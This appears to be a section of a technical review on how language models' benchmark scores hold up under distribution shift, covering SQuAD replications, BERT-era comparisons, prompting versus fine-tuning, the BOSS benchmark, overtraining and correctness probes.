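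SWE-bench Verified, a leading test of programming ability, consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model solves a problem if its change to the code passes a set of automatic tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit which found that frontier models had seen some of these problems in training, so a high score doesn't show that a model can solve new ones. The audit also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that remembers the original fix has an advantage on these problems too, because the tests accept that fix.

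Contamination can distort effective robustness in either direction. If a model has memorised part of the standard test, the baseline predicts a higher score under shift than the model can reach, so its effective robustness falls. Memorising part of the shifted test raises it.

Prompts, answer formats and scoring rules also belong to the test distribution. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, but a language model can give a correct answer in a form that the scoring program rejects. When Yuan and colleagues asked T5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to find names in text, it scored 0%. After fine-tuning on the task, it scored 46.8% on the standard test. Part of that gain presumably came from learning the required format.

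*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that paraphrasing benchmark questions lowered models' scores significantly but left their ranking fairly stable. This resembles the pattern in vision, where every model loses accuracy under shift but the best model on the standard test usually stays ahead. The drop alone doesn't show whether the models had memorised the original wording or were sensitive to any change in wording.

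Paraphrases test whether a model keeps its answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, while contrast sets use small edits that change the correct answer. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) argues that some popular tests of distribution shift were already outdated, but that contrast sets still exposed major weaknesses.

### Question answering with known training data

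SQuAD is a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, where each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. Its main score, F1, measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in a correct answer. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated SQuAD's collection procedure with passages from four sources. They then tested more than 100 models that developers had submitted to SQuAD's public ranking.

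SQuAD's organisers had kept the test set private, so the models could not have trained on it. But developers had spent years choosing models by their test scores, which can also inflate those scores. The researchers therefore divided the difference between old and new scores into the effects of reusing the test set, the change in distribution, and sampling error. New passages from Wikipedia, the source of the original test set, isolate the effect of reuse.

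| Source of passages | Average change, models | Average drop, humans | Slope of the trend | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 1.5 | – | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

Models' scores on the new Wikipedia questions were close to their old scores and rose with them in a nearly straight line. If repeated use of the old test set had inflated the old scores, the new ones should have levelled off among the best models. Repeated use therefore explains little of the 17-point drop on Amazon reviews. Harder questions also explain little of it, since the researchers, who answered the questions themselves after practising on 500 examples, scored only 3 points lower.

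The trends look like those for ImageNet models. Models with higher SQuAD scores tended to score higher on every new source, and each extra point on SQuAD came with about 1.36 extra points on Amazon reviews. But the best models still scored well below humans on the Amazon reviews.

### Pre-trained transformers and older models

BERT and its successors are transformers trained on large amounts of text before they are fine-tuned. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu et al., 2020) compares them with older language models on seven datasets. Some of the older models used word counts. Others took ready-made vectors for single words and combined them with an average, a convolutional network or an LSTM (a network that reads a sentence word by word).

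On one task, the models trained on captions of still images to judge how similar two sentences were. An LSTM's correlation with human judgements fell from 0.76 on image captions to 0.38 on video captions. The correlation for RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pre-training data, stayed at 0.94.

RoBERTa also had much higher standard accuracy, and the study didn't fit a baseline to control for this. However, the study's results for film reviews include models with nearly equal standard accuracy. The models in the next table were trained on long reviews by ordinary viewers (IMDb), and the shifted test uses short extracts from professional reviews (SST-2).

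| Model | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | 91.3% | 79.9% |
| Convolutional network with GloVe word vectors | 91.0% | 80.0% |
| Convolutional network with word2vec word vectors | 91.0% | 83.0% |
| BERT Base | 91.8% | 87.6% |
| RoBERTa | 94.3% | 91.0% |

BERT Base was less than a point ahead of the older models on the standard test but between 4 and 8 points ahead under shift. The amount of pre-training text can't fully explain this, because GloVe's word vectors came from about 840 billion tokens (words or parts of words), compared with about 3 billion for BERT. But BERT learns to process whole passages, while GloVe provides only a vector for each word.

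The raw drop was misleading in another test, on news articles. An older model trained on CNN articles lost 9.3 points on Daily Mail articles, but one trained on the Daily Mail gained 6.2 points on CNN. The Daily Mail questions were harder. On those questions, the model trained on CNN scored 29.7% and the model trained on the Daily Mail scored 30.8%, so training on CNN instead of the Daily Mail lowered the score by only about one point.

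A model can also handle unfamiliar text by flagging it. Hendrycks and colleagues gave film-review classifiers texts that weren't reviews, such as news and sentences from translation datasets, and flagged any text on which the classifier had low confidence. With a threshold that caught 95% of the non-reviews, BERT Large wrongly flagged 30.5% of real reviews. RoBERTa wrongly flagged 43.0%, although it was 2 percentage points more accurate at classifying reviews. A model based on word counts wrongly flagged 88.4%.

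Pre-training didn't make models more robust to every kind of difficult data. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models on noisy data and found the pre-trained transformers less robust than the older models. Similarly, CLIP performed much better on new kinds of images than on corrupted ones.

### Fine-tuning or prompting?

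A language model can do a task without any change to its weights. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only the question and any passage it refers to, while in-context learning adds a few solved examples. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared both methods with fine-tuning. The study evaluated more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, using SQuAD as the standard test and 15 other question-answering datasets to test performance under distribution shift.

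The baseline came from fully fine-tuned models with a new head that marks where the answer starts and ends. Zero-shot and in-context models were well above it. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two scored similarly under distribution shift.

Fine-tuning GPT models on more examples, from 16 up to 1,024, raised their SQuAD scores but lowered their effective robustness (ρ), as with CLIP's linear probes on ImageNet.

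When trained on few examples, models that generated the answer with their existing weights kept more robustness than models given a new head. Research on vision models found that a poor starting head causes damage and that fine-tuning works better when it resembles pre-training. Either finding could explain the difference, but this comparison can't separate them, and the most robust of these models were also larger than the others.

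On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, the advantage of prompting held only for the two large models, GPT-J and OPT-175B. Only the fine-tuned models were trained on SQuAD, so the baseline may make the zero-shot models look more robust than they are. Shi and colleagues found the same weakness in comparisons with CLIP.

### How a benchmark can favour one side

Yuan and colleagues built BOSS, a collection of 20 datasets covering five tasks. Each task has one standard dataset and three shifted ones. They compared small models fine-tuned on the standard datasets with larger models that were given only prompts. The table shows the results for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, when prompted with solved examples from the standard dataset. Each cell gives the score on the standard dataset, then the average score on the three shifted ones. Scores are accuracy for the first three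 tasks and F1 for the others.

| Task | Small fine-tuned model | text-davinci-003 with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 90.9 / 57.5 | 84.6 / 73.7 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 / 59.6 | 78.2 / 68.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 89.4 / 45.5 | 71.2 / 53.2 |
| Finding names | 79.9 / 54.2 | 48.6 / 48.5 |
| Answering questions from a passage | 93.1 / 50.8 | 82.3 / 60.6 |

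The fine-tuned model did better on every standard test, but the prompted model had the better average under shift on four of the five tasks. Yuan and colleagues conclude that users should prefer large models with in-context learning for shifted data. However, the prompted model did better on only 9 of the 15 individual shifted datasets, and gpt-3.5-turbo, a newer model, did better on only 7.

The study's design also favours prompting in two ways. First, the researchers preferred shifted datasets on which a fine-tuned model did worst, much as the makers of ImageNet-A kept pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. They left out IMDb, where a model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews had scored 92.7%, and kept DynaSent, where it had scored 47.4%. Second, the prompted models were far larger than the fine-tuned ones. In a comparison using only T5-3B, fine-tuning beat zero-shot use on 13 of the 15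 shifts.

When Yuan and colleagues varied the size and training of fine-tuned models, accuracy on standard and shifted test data usually rose together. The main exception was the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. As standard accuracy on this task rose, accuracy on ANLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool models, first fell and then recovered. The researchers suggest that models first learn a spurious feature, such as how many words the two sentences share, and later learn the task itself.

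On one dataset the trend only fell. AdvCivil contains online comments altered by adversarial attacks, and models with higher standard accuracy on toxic comments did worse on it. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to spurious features that the attacks remove, but the results for prompted models suggest a simpler possibility:

| Prompted model | Standard accuracy | Accuracy on AdvCivil |
|---|---|---|
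| T0-3B, no examples | 10.6% | 80.9% |
| LLaMA-7B, no examples | 67.7% | 43.7% |
| LLaMA-7B with examples | 89.7% | 20.2% |

The accuracies in the first and last rows add up to about 100% in each column, as they would if T0-3B called almost every comment toxic and LLaMA-7B, when given examples, called almost every comment harmless. About 11% of the standard comments and 81% of those in AdvCivil would then be toxic. A model that leans towards "harmless" would therefore be more accurate on the standard set than on AdvCivil, even without any spurious feature in the text. If this reading is right, LLaMA-7B achieved the highest standard accuracy in the comparison, 89.7%, while hardly distinguishing between comments.

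### Can a language model have too much pre-training?

Later work found that more pre-training can improve a language model yet make it perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, saved at different points in pre-training, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, copies with more pre-training always performed better. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one trained on 1.5 trillion.

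The copy with more pre-training was also up to 3% worse at following instructions, so the loss wasn't limited to unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the copies to answer questions about images, scores on that task kept improving with longer pre-training. Scores on some of the text benchmarks fell, which a developer who checked only the image task would have missed.

To find the cause, the researchers pre-trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time, added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, and measured perplexity (lower is better) on web text. Models pre-trained for longer had lower perplexity before the noise was added, but the same noise raised it more. For example, suppose three models, in order of increasing pre-training, have perplexities of 30, 25 and 24, and the noise adds 1, 2 and 5. They end at 31, 27 and 29, so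 the middle model is now the best. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

A smaller learning rate reduces the damage but can also prevent the model from learning the new task well. In Kumar and colleagues' theory of feature distortion, the damage comes from a poor starting head. Here, the damage depends on how sensitive the pre-trained weights have become, which a better head wouldn't necessarily change.

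It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. Springer and colleagues didn't observe the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. But that model was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B and about 1,900 for Llama-3-8B. If this ratio is what matters, commercially important models may be closer to showing the effect than the 7-billion-parameter test suggests. The experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model is trained to imitate given answers. The researchers left reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers, to future work.

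### Probes that predict whether an answer is correct

Researchers can train a small network, called a probe, to predict whether a language model's answer is right based on the model's internal representations. This would help users decide which answers to check. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 such probes, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and tested them under increasingly large distribution shifts.

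Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio. It discards answers in order of the probe's doubt and tracks the average quality of those that remain. If A is the area under the resulting curve,

ratio = (A of the probe − A of random order) / (A of perfect order − A of random order).

The table shows results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B. A perfect probe scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The last column uses the probability the model gave to its own answer, which requires no training.

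| Training data for the probe | Middle-layer probe | Final-layer probe | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Many datasets, but not the test's | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The two probes differ by only 0.09 on familiar data. When the training data comes from a different task, the gap can reach almost 0.5, and the final-layer probe is worse than random. Results on familiar data therefore gave little indication of how much the choice of layer would matter under shift, where both probes also did worse than the untrained measure.

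The representation still contains information about whether an answer is correct. Stacey and colleagues report that linear probes work well when trained and tested on the same distribution. The way the representation encodes correctness seems to change between datasets, so a probe fitted to one works poorly on another. Heads fitted to one laboratory's blood cells had a similar problem. Fitting a new probe would help, but it requires graded answers from the new source.

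For long answers, such as summaries, the middle-layer probe's ratio fell from 0.32 on familiar data to between 0.03 and 0.12 under shift. Changing the scoring rule mattered as much as changing the texts. The researchers usually graded answers with AlignScore, a program that checks factual consistency. A probe trained on another language model's grades and tested against AlignScore had a ratio of −0.08 on long answers, even without a change of dataset, compared with 0.39 for a probe trained on AlignScore.

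Stacey and colleagues also combined the two signals, using the probe for inputs near its training data and relying increasingly on answer probability for inputs further away. For short answers from Llama, the combined method scored 0.66 on familiar data and at least 0.57 under every shift. It gave no such protection for long answers, where answer probability alone is no better than chance.

### Which findings from vision carry over?

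The question-answering studies confirm that scores on standard and shifted data rise together along a predictable trend, that zero-shot models tend to lie above this trend, and that training on more task data brings them back towards it. They also confirm that methods designed for robustness often add little. Two such methods made no noticeable difference in the tests by Awadalla and colleagues. One of them, a form of adversarial training called FreeLB, improved results on 13 of the 20 BOSS datasets that Yuan and colleagues tested, but mostly by small amounts.

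Linear probes on frozen image encoders often beat full fine-tuning under large shifts, but Awadalla and colleagues found that methods that train only a small share of a language model's parameters were no more robust than full fine-tuning. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because most of the language model methods still change the representation that reaches the head.

The findings on model size seem to contradict earlier work on vision more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT lost as much performance under distribution shift as smaller ones, whereas larger image models had lost less. But the *CNS-Bench* results suggest that much of the benefit of size in vision may come from higher standard accuracy, so language and vision models may differ less than the raw drops in performance suggest.

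The evidence on how pre-training data affects robustness is weaker for language models. RoBERTa was trained on more varied data than BERT Large and was more robust, but the two models also differ in other ways. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the training images most similar to a test set and retrained CLIP, but none of these studies does the equivalent for a language model. Doing so would show how much of a language model's apparent robustness comes from training on text similar to the test set, but it requires access to the full pre-training data. These studies also don't test whether averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning, which worked so well for CLIP, preserves a language model's accuracy under natural shifts.
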